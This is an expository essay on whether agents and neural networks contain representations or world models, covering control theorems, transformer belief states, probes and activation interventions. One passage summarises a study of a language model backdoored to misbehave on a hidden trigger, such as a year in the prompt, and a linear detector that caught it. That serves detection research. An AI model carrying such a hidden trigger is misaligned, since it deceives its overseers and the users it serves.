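A neuron's activation decays at a rate that depends on τ, while other neurons raise or lower it through connections of strength *w*. The function *s* keeps each signal between 0 and 1, *g* and *b* adjust how the signal depends on activation, and *I* is any input from a sensor. Fitzpatrick used simulated evolution to choose the parameter values, and a population of 100 networks produced a fully competent agent after several thousand generations.

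The agent did not use shape. Seen from below, the standard circle was 30 units wide and the standard diamond 42.4. The agent avoided a circle 42.4 units wide and caught a diamond only 30 units wide. Only two of its sensors mattered for the choice. They detected a circle at separate times, with a gap between them, while their detections of a diamond overlapped. Fitzpatrick could make the agent approach or avoid the object by artificially changing the length of this gap.

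Every activation correlated with the object's width, so correlations could not show which neurons mattered. Fitzpatrick therefore slightly perturbed each of the five middle neurons at various moments. Perturbing three of them had little effect. Perturbing either of the other two could make the agent treat the object as the opposite shape, but only during a short period of the fall. Those two neurons are the best candidates for representing something about the object, but it is unclear whether that would be its width or the gap between the sensor signals. The gap also depends on how far away the object is, so the agent might misclassify an object of the right width at an unusual distance.

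Beer analysed an agent of this kind in 2003 without assigning contents to its states. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Clark describes one of Beer's graphs, which plots the object's height, its horizontal position relative to the agent and the output of one neuron. The environment, the body and the nervous system each supply one variable, and Beer can study how the three change together. He concluded that the network alone does not "know" the difference between circles and diamonds, and that this distinction emerges only as the network, body and environment interact.

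The philosopher Clark doubts that this approach will be enough for people. A child playing the same task as a video game might move the wrong way and realise at once that it was a mistake, so her judgement would be right even though her movement was wrong. Beer's agent has no judgements apart from its movements, so misrepresenting the object would be no different from failing to respond well to it.

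### Two analyses of one agent

A dynamical explanation does not have to exclude representations. Zednik (2011) points out that some dynamical explanations describe mechanisms, and that researchers may be able to look for representations in those mechanisms.

In 2015, Beer and Paul Williams compared the two kinds of analysis on an agent with a harder task. The agent watches one object fall, then has to catch a second object if it is smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise. In their dynamical analysis, Beer and Williams traced the path of the network's state through each trial. Early in the second object's fall, all the paths head towards a single attractor, a state the network would settle into if its input stayed fixed. Later there are two attractors, one for catching and one for avoiding, and the paths separate.

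Their information-theoretic analysis measured how much each neuron's activation reduced uncertainty about the objects' sizes at each moment. They used this to find which neurons still carried information about the first object's size when its fall ended. One neuron carried the most information about relative size when the paths for catching and avoiding were furthest apart.

The results are consistent, but neither analysis replaces the other. A path describes what happens in one trial, whereas mutual information depends on how a neuron's activation varies across many trials with objects of different sizes. The dynamical analysis shows how the agent catches or avoids the object, and the information analysis shows where information about the missing object is. That information need not stay in the network. *Information and dynamics in brain body environment systems*, the Max Planck Institute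 for Mathematics in the Sciences' summary of a talk by Beer, reports that some agents evolve strategies that depend strongly on the body, while others rely on it very little. For example, an agent could move to a position that depends on the first object's size and so use its location as a memory.

### States shaped by a history of interaction

It is harder to say what a state represents when an agent and its environment constantly change each other. A robot vacuum cleaner might have a counter that goes up by one at every bump, and then turn left if the new count is odd and right if it is even. The count affects the robot's route, and the route affects when it next bumps into something. After twenty minutes the count might be 37 while the robot is beside the sofa, under the table or in the middle of an empty floor, so 37 does not correspond to anything in the room at that moment.

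Bosse, Jonker and Treur (2004), in *Representational content and the reciprocal interplay of agent and environment*, argue that the usual approach of correlating internal states with external ones does not apply in such cases. Building on the work of the philosopher Mark Bickhard, they instead specify a state's content by relating it to the patterns of past interaction that produce it and the patterns of future interaction that follow. For the vacuum cleaner, a count of 37 means that it has bumped into things 37 times and will turn right after the next bump. Bosse and his colleagues tested their specifications on simulated runs and proved that they follow from the simulation's basic rules.

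The part about the past has the same weakness as the long sum for associative strength, since it only restates the rule that produced the state. The part about the future is more promising if the environment can prove it wrong. In Bickhard's version of the frog, interacting with the surroundings leaves the frog in one of two internal states. Neither state describes what is out there, but the frog may have a learned or inherited expectation that after one of them it can eat by flicking its tongue in a certain way. If it does so and gets no food, the expectation was wrong, and the frog itself could detect this. The vacuum cleaner's right turn involves no such expectation, because it happens whatever the room is like.

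A state can also depend on a history of interaction and still match something in the present. In 2007 Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer evolved agents that had to learn which of two smells went with edible food, although the pairing sometimes reversed without warning. In one of the simplest successful agents, the state of a three-neuron network followed one of two cycles, depending on which smell currently went with edible food. Many sequences of smells and meals could lead to the same cycle, but they all indicated the same current pairing.

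### Representation-hungry tasks

In 1994 Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that the usual examples of systems without representations are too easy, since a system like the governor never loses contact with the engine. They called a task "representation-hungry" if it involves absent, future or merely possible things, or if it requires the same response to things that share only an abstract property. Planning next year's holiday is a task of the first kind, because the planner cannot react to signals from a holiday that hasn't happened yet. Sorting valuable objects from worthless ones is of the second kind, because valuable objects have no single shape or colour in common.

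Keijzer (2002), in *Representation in dynamical and embodied cognition*, discusses a robot, designed by Christopher Longuet-Higgins, that moves around a table and rings a bell when it reaches the edge, although it has no sensors for edges. Its main wheels drive two small wheels, which move a piece of sandpaper under its base. The sandpaper has the same shape as the table, and the small wheels' position on it matches the robot's position on the table. When a small wheel reaches a ridge at the edge of the sandpaper, it closes a circuit and the bell rings. If the main wheels slipped, the positions would no longer match and the bell would ring in the wrong place, much as wheel slip spoils a rover's estimate of its position.

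Keijzer, who sympathises with van Gelder, uses the robot to show that in traditional cognitive science a representation is part of an internal model that guides behaviour when the senses provide too little information. An internal state that merely varies with something outside is not a representation in this sense, so the governor's arms don't qualify, although the sandpaper does. Keijzer argues that the internal states in dynamical explanations play such a different role that scientists should not call them representations.

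He also argues that fewer tasks need such a model than people think. To cross a city, someone may only have to recognise a few places where they need to turn, and follow the streets between them. Other philosophers, including Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, have used the success of simple robots to argue that we might explain most cognition without representations. *Radicalizing Enactivism?* objects that the robots' success does not show this, and that no one has yet extended such explanations to any sophisticated ability.

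Beer and Williams's agent gives some support to both sides. Its task is mildly representation-hungry, because the agent has to compare a second object with a first that is no longer there. A small network of continuously changing neurons can do this without symbols or a map, but some state of the agent has to preserve information about the first object's size, and that state guides its response to the second. This is close to what Clark and Toribio expected. It doesn't show that every such task needs an internal model, although some mathematical theorems seem to support such a general requirement.

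### Language models as look-up tables

Another non-representational account treats a language model as a look-up table, a stored list that pairs each input with an output. On this account, the model retrieves a reply, or picks one at random from several, without using any internal state that stands for a feature of the input. Yetman finds this idea in several critics of language models, including Emily Bender and her colleagues, who describe a model as stitching together sequences of words from its training data.

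In principle, a table can compute any function with a finite number of possible inputs, so behaviour alone cannot rule out that a system uses one. But the table may be impractically large. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible sequences of ten tokens. A table with a row for each sequence would have about 10³⁵ times as many rows as a trillion-parameter model has parameters.

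Most of these sequences are nonsense, so a practical table could leave them out. If only 20 tokens could sensibly come next at each step, there would still be 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, sensible sequences of twenty tokens. A training text of ten trillion tokens contains at most 10¹³ different sequences of that length. A model that had only memorised its training text would therefore lack almost every row of the table, even for prompts no longer than a sentence.

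Yetman also cites experiments, including one with networks trained on board games, in which models handle inputs they are unlikely to have memorised. In another, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) gave a language model sixty examples that paired colour names with codes for the amounts of red, green and blue. The examples all came from one part of the colour spectrum and the test colours from another. The correct name was among the model's three most likely answers 34 per cent of the time. Patel and Pavlick then rotated the codes, so that each name had a new code but the colours kept their distances and directions from one another, and the figure was 36 per cent. When they shuffled the pairs at random, it was 13 per cent. Memorised pairs would not help with the rotated codes, so the model was probably using the relations among the colours.

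Defenders of the table account can reply that the table is approximate and groups similar inputs together. Yetman imagines a program that translates English into French by comparing pairs of adjacent letters. The word "kitty" is new to the program, but it shares the pairs *ki*, *it* and *tt* with "kitten", so the program outputs *chaton*. Yetman thinks this program still relies on representations, because it compares the new word with stored representations of features of the input. He makes a similar point about the writer Ted Chiang's description of a language model as a blurry compressed copy of the web, arguing that compression may be how the model forms its representations.

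Even if Yetman is right, the program represents spelling at most. "Kitchen" also shares three letter pairs with "kitten" (*ki*, *it* and *en*), so the program might translate it as *chaton*. Showing that a system is not an exact look-up table does not establish whether its states represent animals, words or strings of letters.

It also leaves open whether the system has representations at all. Yetman regards them as the only serious alternative once the table account fails. But the governor has no table, copes with new loads and steam pressures, and can be explained without representations. Yetman accepts that behaviour never settles the matter. A driver who reaches her children's school from an unfamiliar street might have a mental map, but she might also have tried every route or kept turning right out of habit. So the next step with a language model is to examine its internal states.

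### When a representational reading adds nothing

A description without representations may be enough if the proposed content could never be false while the system was working normally. We can check this by looking for a situation in which the state would occur without the condition it supposedly represents. If the vacuum cleaner's count represents the number of past bumps, it can be wrong only if the counter is faulty. But the sandpaper robot's estimate of its position can be wrong even when every part works, for example if someone moves the robot to another spot on the table.

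A second check is whether the state responds in the same way to different proximal conditions that have the same distal cause. The governor's arms respond to the engine's speed only through the spinning of the spindle, so describing the spindle's effect is enough. Fitzpatrick's agent does little better on this check, because it depends on the gap between two sensor signals. By contrast, a guard who can recognise an intruder by shape, sound or smell responds to many combinations of signals whose common cause is the intruder.

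The most important test is whether adding the proposed contents to the best description we have without them lets us predict anything new. For the governor it doesn't, because we can already predict what the arms and engine will do from their equations. Bechtel's reading therefore allows for error but fails the other two tests.

The equations for Beer and Williams's agent are also complete, so anyone could predict all its behaviour by running them. But knowing which state carries the first object's size suggests a particular experiment. If someone changed that state to the one that usually follows a larger object, the agent should catch some second objects that it would otherwise have avoided. An experimenter could calculate the same result from the equations, but would not learn from them which of the many possible changes to try. Similarly, a language model's developers can use its weights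 to calculate its output for any input, so a claim about what its activations represent is useful mainly if it predicts how changing them will change what the model does.

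## Must a successful agent contain a model of its environment?

We can explain how Watt's governor controls an engine without mentioning representations. Yet several theorems seem to prove that anything that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them. These theorems use "model" in different senses, so they prove different things.

### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) contains the best known of these theorems. According to its abstract, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two share a structure.

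The proof concerns three variables. The system's state S varies at random, like the weather outside a house. The regulator observes S exactly and responds with an action R, such as a heating setting. S and R together determine an outcome Z, such as the temperature indoors. A regulator is good if it minimizes the entropy of Z and never chooses at random between actions that lead to the same outcome.

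Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot with equal probability, and the right setting for each brings the room to 20 degrees. On cold days, one regulator chooses with equal probability between the right setting and one that leaves the room at 15. The room is then at 20 degrees five times out of six, and the entropy of its temperature is 0.65 bits. Always choosing the right setting would reduce this to 0. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* works through a similar case and shows that, in general, a regulator that mixes actions with different outcomes in the same state could lower the entropy by always choosing the action whose outcome is more common overall. The best simple regulator therefore takes one action in each state, so R is a function of S.

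The theorem proves only this, and the function may be constant. If a house is so well insulated that one setting keeps it at 20 degrees in any weather, the best simple regulator never changes the setting, so the setting carries no information about the weather.

John Wentworth makes a related criticism in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). The theorem shows that a good regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the system's state, S, and then acts on it, but it doesn't show that any regulator goes through those steps. Even a regulator that just copied S would count as a model.

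Wentworth also describes conditions under which an agent must store something like a model. Information must arrive in two stages, and the second must be able to present a wide enough variety of choices. The agent must also keep as little as possible from the first stage while still choosing optimally after the second. Suppose an agent glimpses a card, and someone later offers it a ticket that pays a pound if the card is red. The agent should buy at 65 pence if the glimpse made red 70 per cent likely, but not if it made red 60 per cent likely. So its memory must differ between the two cases, and if any price might come up, it must differ for every difference in probability. Two glimpses that both make red 70 per cent likely should leave the same memory, because distinguishing them would waste space. The agent's memory is then equivalent to the probability that the card is red. This is a much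 better candidate for a representation than a heating setting, since the agent must store it before knowing which decision it will face.

### A controller that mirrors a disturbance

Conant and Ashby's regulator sees the system's state directly, but many controllers only detect how far something is from its target. Let *x* be the difference between a room's temperature and its target, *u* the controller's adjustment to the heating, and *d* the warmth from sunshine. Suppose that

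*x*′ = −*x* + *u* + *d* and *u*′ = −*x*,

where the prime means rate of change. The controller lowers the heating for as long as the room is too warm. Engineers call this integral control, because *u* adds up all the past errors (with their signs reversed).

When the system is at rest, neither variable changes, so the second equation gives *x* = 0 and the first gives *u* = −*d*. The heating adjustment exactly offsets the sunshine, although the controller has no light sensor and its rule doesn't include *d*. The two don't cancel while the system is settling, as the table shows for a case where the sun comes out at time 0 and *d* jumps from 0 to 2.

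| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0 | 1.07 | 0.84 | 0.27 | −0.18 | 0.00 |
| *u* | 0 | −0.68 | −1.70 | −2.25 | −2.15 | −2.00 |

We have some reason to say that *u* represents the sunshine, because at rest it carries perfect information about *d*, however the system got there. This interpretation also helps explain one kind of failure. If the thermometer reads 1 degree too high, the system settles with *u* at −3 and the room 1 degree too cold. We could say that the controller overestimates the sunshine by 1 and so heats the room too little.

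A different fault, in the heater, counts against reading *u* as a representation of −*d*. If the heater loses half its power, the system settles with *u* at −4 and the room exactly on target. The controller succeeds even though *u* differs from −*d* by a factor of two. A better candidate for what *u* represents is the adjustment the heater needs, which *u* matches in this case but not when the thermometer is faulty. But *u* is also the adjustment the heater receives, so this reading adds little to the equations except a standard for when the adjustment is right.

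### The internal model principle

In the 1970s, Bruce Francis and W. M. Wonham generalised what integral control does into the internal model principle. Wonham (2018) proves a simple version in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*. He assumes that the outside world produces a signal by a fixed rule, and that the whole system always settles into a state where the controlled quantity is exactly on target. He also assumes that the controller responds only to errors, so it runs on its own once there are none, and that its behaviour reflects every difference between states of the outside world. It follows that, while the controlled quantity is on target, the controller contains a faithful copy of the outside world's dynamics.

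In the heating example, the sunshine stays constant, so the outside world's rule is *d*′ = 0. When *x* = 0, the controller's rule becomes *u*′ = 0, which has the same form. The model is this match between rules, not any particular value of *u*.

The match matters in practice. If the sunshine instead follows a sine wave that repeats every 2π units of time, *x* swings exactly as far as *d* does. Without a controller, *x* would swing only 71 per cent as far. A controller could cancel the wave completely only if it could oscillate at the same frequency by itself.

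Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, question some of the theorem's assumptions. In a noisy room, a controller has to keep correcting small errors, so it never runs on its own. They also find it hard to justify the assumption that each state of the outside world goes with exactly one state of the whole system. Without that assumption, the theorem gives only a model of the whole system, which includes the outside world, the room and the controller.

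They define a model as a map from one system's states to another's that gives the same result whether it is applied before or after the systems change. In the example, the map takes *d* to −*d*. A theorist draws this map from outside, and the controller need not contain any mechanism that uses it. The definition is easy to satisfy. A controller with only one state is a model of any environment that runs by itself, because the map can send every state of the environment to that one state.

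### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

More recent theorems concern what an artificial agent must have learned if it does well at many tasks. They often use the term "world model", which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls surprisingly ambiguous because people apply it to video generators and learned simulators as well as predictive models.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that knows how its environment has changed and must choose well without retraining. Its regret is how much worse its choices are, on average, than the best ones. They prove that if regret is low for a large enough set of changes, an observer can use the agent's choices to work out an approximate causal model of everything that affects its reward. When regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it.

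Their method finds the changes to the environment at which the agent's best choice switches. Suppose an agent should carry an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not. An experimenter announces that she will make it rain with probability *q* and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the agent starts carrying an umbrella when *q* passes 0.375, the normal probability of rain must be 0.2, since 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. The theorem covers only decisions that, like this one, don't affect the environment.

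Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extend the approach to agents whose actions do change their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent always sees which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates of the transition probabilities, the chances that a given action in one state leads to another. The agent receives goals that consist of up to *n* steps, including goals that it can achieve in several ways. Its chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then recover each transition probability P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

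√(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.7, δ is 0.1 and *n* is 101, the error is at most about 0.07.

The observer recovers these probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot has a button that opens a door 70 per cent of the time. The observer asks it to press the button ten times, with the goal that the door opens either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The robot must commit to one of these outcomes with its first action. The best choice is "more than *r*" when *r* is 6, which has a 65 per cent chance of success, and "at most *r*" when *r* is 7, which has a 62 per cent chance. If an optimal robot switches to "at most *r*" when *r* reaches 7, the observer can infer that the door opens between about 64 and 74 per cent of the time. More presses would narrow the range.

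Richens and colleagues also prove that agents that pursue only immediate goals need no world model. To open the door at once, a robot only has to know which of its buttons works best, not whether that button works 90 per cent of the time or 20 per cent.

They tested a simplified procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover these agents. The recovered model still had a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to pursue longer goals. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) has since extended the theorem to agents that cannot see the whole state of their environment, and to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half.

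How much an agent must know about its environment depends on its tasks. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) notes that a policy optimal for a single reward does not contain full information about the environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) adds that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish two states if its goals never depend on the difference. To infer the environment from a policy, an observer must also know that the agent is competent. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that without this assumption, one can construct a different environment in which the same policy would perform well, so the policy doesn't reveal which environment is the real one.

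Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that there is information about the environment in the agent's policy, which is its whole pattern of responses to goals and past events. From a table listing the best action for every goal and every history, an observer could work out that the door opens 70 per cent of the time, although no entry contains that number and no single internal state stands for it. Like a look-up table for text, this table would be far too large to store, and keeping the transition probabilities instead would be an efficient way to compress it. This is a good reason to look for variables for these probabilities inside a capable agent, but it doesn't prove that they are there. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not show that an agent uses the model, for example to plan.

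*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) comes closer to the question of vehicles. The earlier theorems show how to recover the model by giving the agent different tasks and comparing its responses. This paper instead considers agents that aren't told which task they face and, as Wentworth did, examines what they must keep in memory.

### When can we read states as beliefs?

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) start from a machine's internal states instead of its behaviour. Their interpretation map assigns each state a belief, a probability distribution over some hidden variable. The interpreter must also supply a model of how the hidden variable changes and produces the machine's inputs. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the new state's belief is the one Bayes' rule gives.

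One of their examples is a machine that stores only the difference between its counts of two kinds of observation, such as heads and tails. We can read it as working out which of two coins someone is tossing, one that lands heads 60 per cent of the time or one that does so 40 per cent of the time. If the coins were equally likely at first and the machine has counted *k* more heads than tails, the odds on the first coin are 1.5ᵏ to 1, so when *k* is 3 the first coin is 77 per cent likely. We could equally suppose that the coins land heads 80 and 20 per cent of the time. The odds are then 4ᵏ to 1, and the same state means that the first coin is 98 per cent likely. Under both interpretations, the machine follows Bayes' rule on every toss.

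Virgo, Biehl and McGregor conclude that a machine's dynamics alone cannot determine which interpretation is correct, though they leave open that its designer's intentions or its evolutionary history could. Their definition also places no condition on the real environment, so a machine's beliefs can be consistent but wrong. The counter, for example, would have the same beliefs if someone were choosing heads and tails by hand. However, a finite machine has only trivial interpretations if every input could move it from any state to any other, so a little noise can rule out a nontrivial exact Bayesian interpretation.

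Many more agents have beliefs in a weaker sense. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. These beliefs are sets of possibilities, without probabilities. For example, an observer could pair each internal state of the agent with all the environmental states in which an agent in that internal state would keep succeeding. While the agent succeeds, the true state of the environment is always in the set. Even the Watt governor has beliefs in this sense as long as it keeps the engine near the right speed. If an agent would succeed whatever its environment was like, its set contains every possibility and the belief is trivial. The theorem applies to so many agents because its definition of belief is weak and the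 observer supplies the interpretation.

### Belief states in transformers

An experimenter who generates the data for a neural network can know in advance which beliefs an ideal observer would have. A hidden Markov process moves at random between hidden states and produces a symbol, or token, at each step. To predict its output as well as possible, an observer has to track the probability of each hidden state. These probabilities are the observer's belief state.

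*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that endlessly repeats three steps, producing 0, then 1, then a random bit. Someone who starts watching at an unknown point gives each step a probability of one third. If the first token is 1, it came either from the second step, which always produces 1, or from the third, which does so half the time. The odds are therefore 2 to 1 that the random bit is next. If another 1 follows, it must have been the random bit, so the next token must be 0.

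In general, if η is the row of probabilities for the hidden states, the belief after seeing token *x* is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Each entry in the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the chance that the process produces *x* while moving from one particular state to another. **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Two belief states can give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. In the example, 0 and 1 are equally likely before the observer has seen anything. They are also equally likely after the sequence 01, but the observer then knows that the token after next will be 0. A network trained only to predict the next token must therefore still preserve such differences to predict later tokens well.

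Shai and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on data from two processes. The first, called Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle. The points that an ideal observer could reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. For every input, the team recorded the 64 activations at the end of the network's last layer and used linear regression to predict the belief state from them. The predictions reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

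The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when the team fitted the regression to 20 per cent of the inputs and applied it to the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the regression placed every point near the middle of the triangle, so the method does not produce the pattern from just any set of activations.

The second process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The regression found these states in the combined activations from all the layers, but not in any single layer. The distances between belief states in the network closely matched the theoretical distances (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

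These results are good evidence that the networks carry most of the information an ideal predictor needs, in a form that is easy to read. The task did not require that form. Shai and colleagues report that a transformer built by hand solves the second task perfectly without a linear version of the belief states. They did not test whether their networks calculate beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines how the belief states arise. It interprets attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from earlier tokens, as moving information around in the space of beliefs. It also notes that the same geometry appears in recurrent networks, which read tokens one at a time.

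The processes in the 2024 experiments had only three to five hidden states. A belief state for ordinary language would need more dimensions than a network has, so the network could store only a compressed version.

Even a perfect fit would not show which hidden process a network represents, because infinitely many processes can produce the same tokens. For example, we could replace the random-bit step with two identical steps and use a coin toss to choose between them. An ideal observer would divide the old step's probability equally between the two new ones, and a linear regression would recover the new beliefs as well as it recovered the old. Shai and colleagues expect networks to learn the smallest version of a process, which would exclude the extra step.

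That still leaves open whether the network represents the state of the hidden process or only which tokens are likely to follow. A regression would succeed equally well in either case, because the probability of any future sequence of tokens is a linear function of the belief state. If the regression can recover one from the network's activations, it can also recover the other.

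## How is a representational claim about a neural network tested?

Researchers use "feature" for both vehicles (the internal states that represent something) and contents (what those states represent), so they can easily confuse two lines of research that Williams and colleagues keep apart. One looks for the vehicle of a chosen content, such as the direction that carries the language of a text. The other starts with a known direction and asks what it represents, which might be the language or only the alphabet. The regression that recovered belief states from transformers found a vehicle but did not establish its content.

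Evidence that supports one claim about a network may not support another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If we can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, then information about refusal can be read from that layer. The layer may still have no effect on refusal, because an earlier layer could influence both its activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they do have an effect, at least for requests like those in the test. This doesn't show that they are the only mechanism for refusal, or that the same change would work against a new trick for getting round the model's safeguards.

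### Probes and their controls

A probe can be accurate because the probe itself has learned the task. Suppose it is trained to label the words in a sentence as nouns, verbs and so on. If the network's activations merely identify each word, a flexible probe can memorise that "table" is usually a noun, even if the network never distinguishes nouns from verbs.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this risk on ELMo, an early language model. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a second probe to predict those labels. ELMo couldn't have learned random labels, so the second probe could succeed only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

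| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes labelled parts of speech about equally well. But the largest learned random labels almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo. Control tasks can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead may arise because words are easier to identify there.

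*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control is too unlike the real task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal probe for that task memorises the label of each word. Low selectivity therefore shows only that a probe could have memorised its answers.

A control is more informative if it targets a shortcut that the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for two large language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict which sets of activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by using their position alone. For the control, the experimenters shuffled the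 labels among activations from the same position. They scored each probe by its chance of ranking a random success above a random failure, where guessing gives 0.5. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, so they use information besides position.

Sometimes a correlation is all we need. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment on a language model that misbehaved when it encountered a hidden trigger, such as a particular year in the prompt. The experimenters built a linear detector by comparing the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The detector scored over 0.99 on a ranking measure for detecting when the trigger was active. It would work equally well as an alarm even if the model never used the information the detector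 reads.

### Removing the information

To find out whether a network uses what a probe reads, we can erase that information and see what the network then gets wrong. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed this test. If *h* is the list of activations and *w* the list of probe weights, the simplest way to erase the information is to subtract the part of *h* that lies along *w*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w* / |*w*|²) *w*.

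Here *h* · *w* is the probe's total, and |*w*|² is the sum of the squared weights. The cat probe from the beginning had weights of 1, 2 and 0, and its total was 3.2 for the activations 0.2, 1.5 and −0.4. Since |*w*|² is 5, we subtract 3.2/5 = 0.64 times the weights from the activations, which leaves −0.44, 0.22 and −0.4. The probe's total is now 0, as it would be for any other picture after the same calculation. If the network still recognises cats, it can do so without this direction.

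Erasing a property usually requires removing more than one direction, which can also damage other information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared several erasure methods on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. An older method trains a probe, erases its direction, and repeats both steps on what is left. Mean projection erases only one direction per class, from the average activations of all other classes to the average for that class. As a control, the researchers erased the same number of random directions. BERT's word prediction accuracy was 94.1 per cent before any erasure, and the table shows its accuracy afterwards.

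| Erased property | Older method (%) | Random control (%) | Mean projection (%) | Random control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations (41 classes) | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Detailed parts of speech (45 classes) | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Basic parts of speech (12 classes) | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

The older method removed 765 directions to erase detailed parts of speech, but removing 765 random directions did even more damage, so the fall in accuracy to 14.6 per cent is not evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. Mean projection removed only 45 directions and lowered accuracy to 65.4 per cent, while removing 45 random directions made almost no difference. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as 1 minus the ratio of performance after the removal to performance before it. The score is 0.31 for removing these parts of speech by mean projection and 0.003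 for removing the 45 random directions.

BERT relied on part-of-speech information more for some words than for others. After mean projection erased the basic parts of speech, accuracy fell by 68 percentage points for determiners such as "the" and by 50 for pronouns, but not at all for verbs. Supplying the correct labels then restored overall accuracy to about 97 per cent, which suggests that most of the loss came from the missing grammatical information.

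Even a clean removal leaves some doubt about what was represented. Williams and colleagues report Harding's objection that the older method can't separate the proposed content from features that occur with it. Mean projection may have the same problem. In Armstrong's pictures of black cats and white dogs, erasing the direction that separates the two animals would also erase their colour. A null result can also mislead, because the network may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

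### Swapping activations between inputs

Swapping activations can reveal more about content, because replacing one value with another should change the output in a particular way. Suppose a language model gives "are" a probability of 0.1 after "The key" and 0.9 after "The dogs". We copy the activations that supposedly carry grammatical number from the second run into the first, and the probability of "are" rises to 0.7. Barez and colleagues measure the effect as

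(patched − original) / (source − original) = (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75.

The swap recovered three quarters of the difference between the two runs. If the model then generates text about keys, we also have some evidence that the activations carried grammatical number and not the whole noun. This fraction can be above 1 or below 0, and it is unreliable when the two inputs give nearly the same output.

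Causal abstraction applies the same idea to a whole hypothesis about how a network works. We write the hypothesis as a small causal model and pair its variables with vehicles in the network. The hypothesis passes if changing a variable in the causal model always has the same effect as changing its vehicle in the network.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it starts by adding the first two. Our causal model has a middle variable, S, for their sum. For the input 1, 2, 3, S is 3 and the output is 6. For 4, 5, 6, S is 9. If we copy that 9 into the first calculation, the causal model gives 9 + 3 = 12. The network should also give 12 when we copy the state of the proposed vehicle for S from its second run into its first. If the vehicle carried only the second number, the network would give 1 + 5 + 3 = 9.

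The choice of inputs matters because a swap can't distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same output. Had the second input been 1, 5, 6, both hypotheses would have predicted 9. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of swaps for which the network's output matches the causal model's. A high score is strong evidence that the network works as the causal model describes, although more than one causal model may score highly. Barez and colleagues note that the sets of components researchers identify typically explain only 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour.

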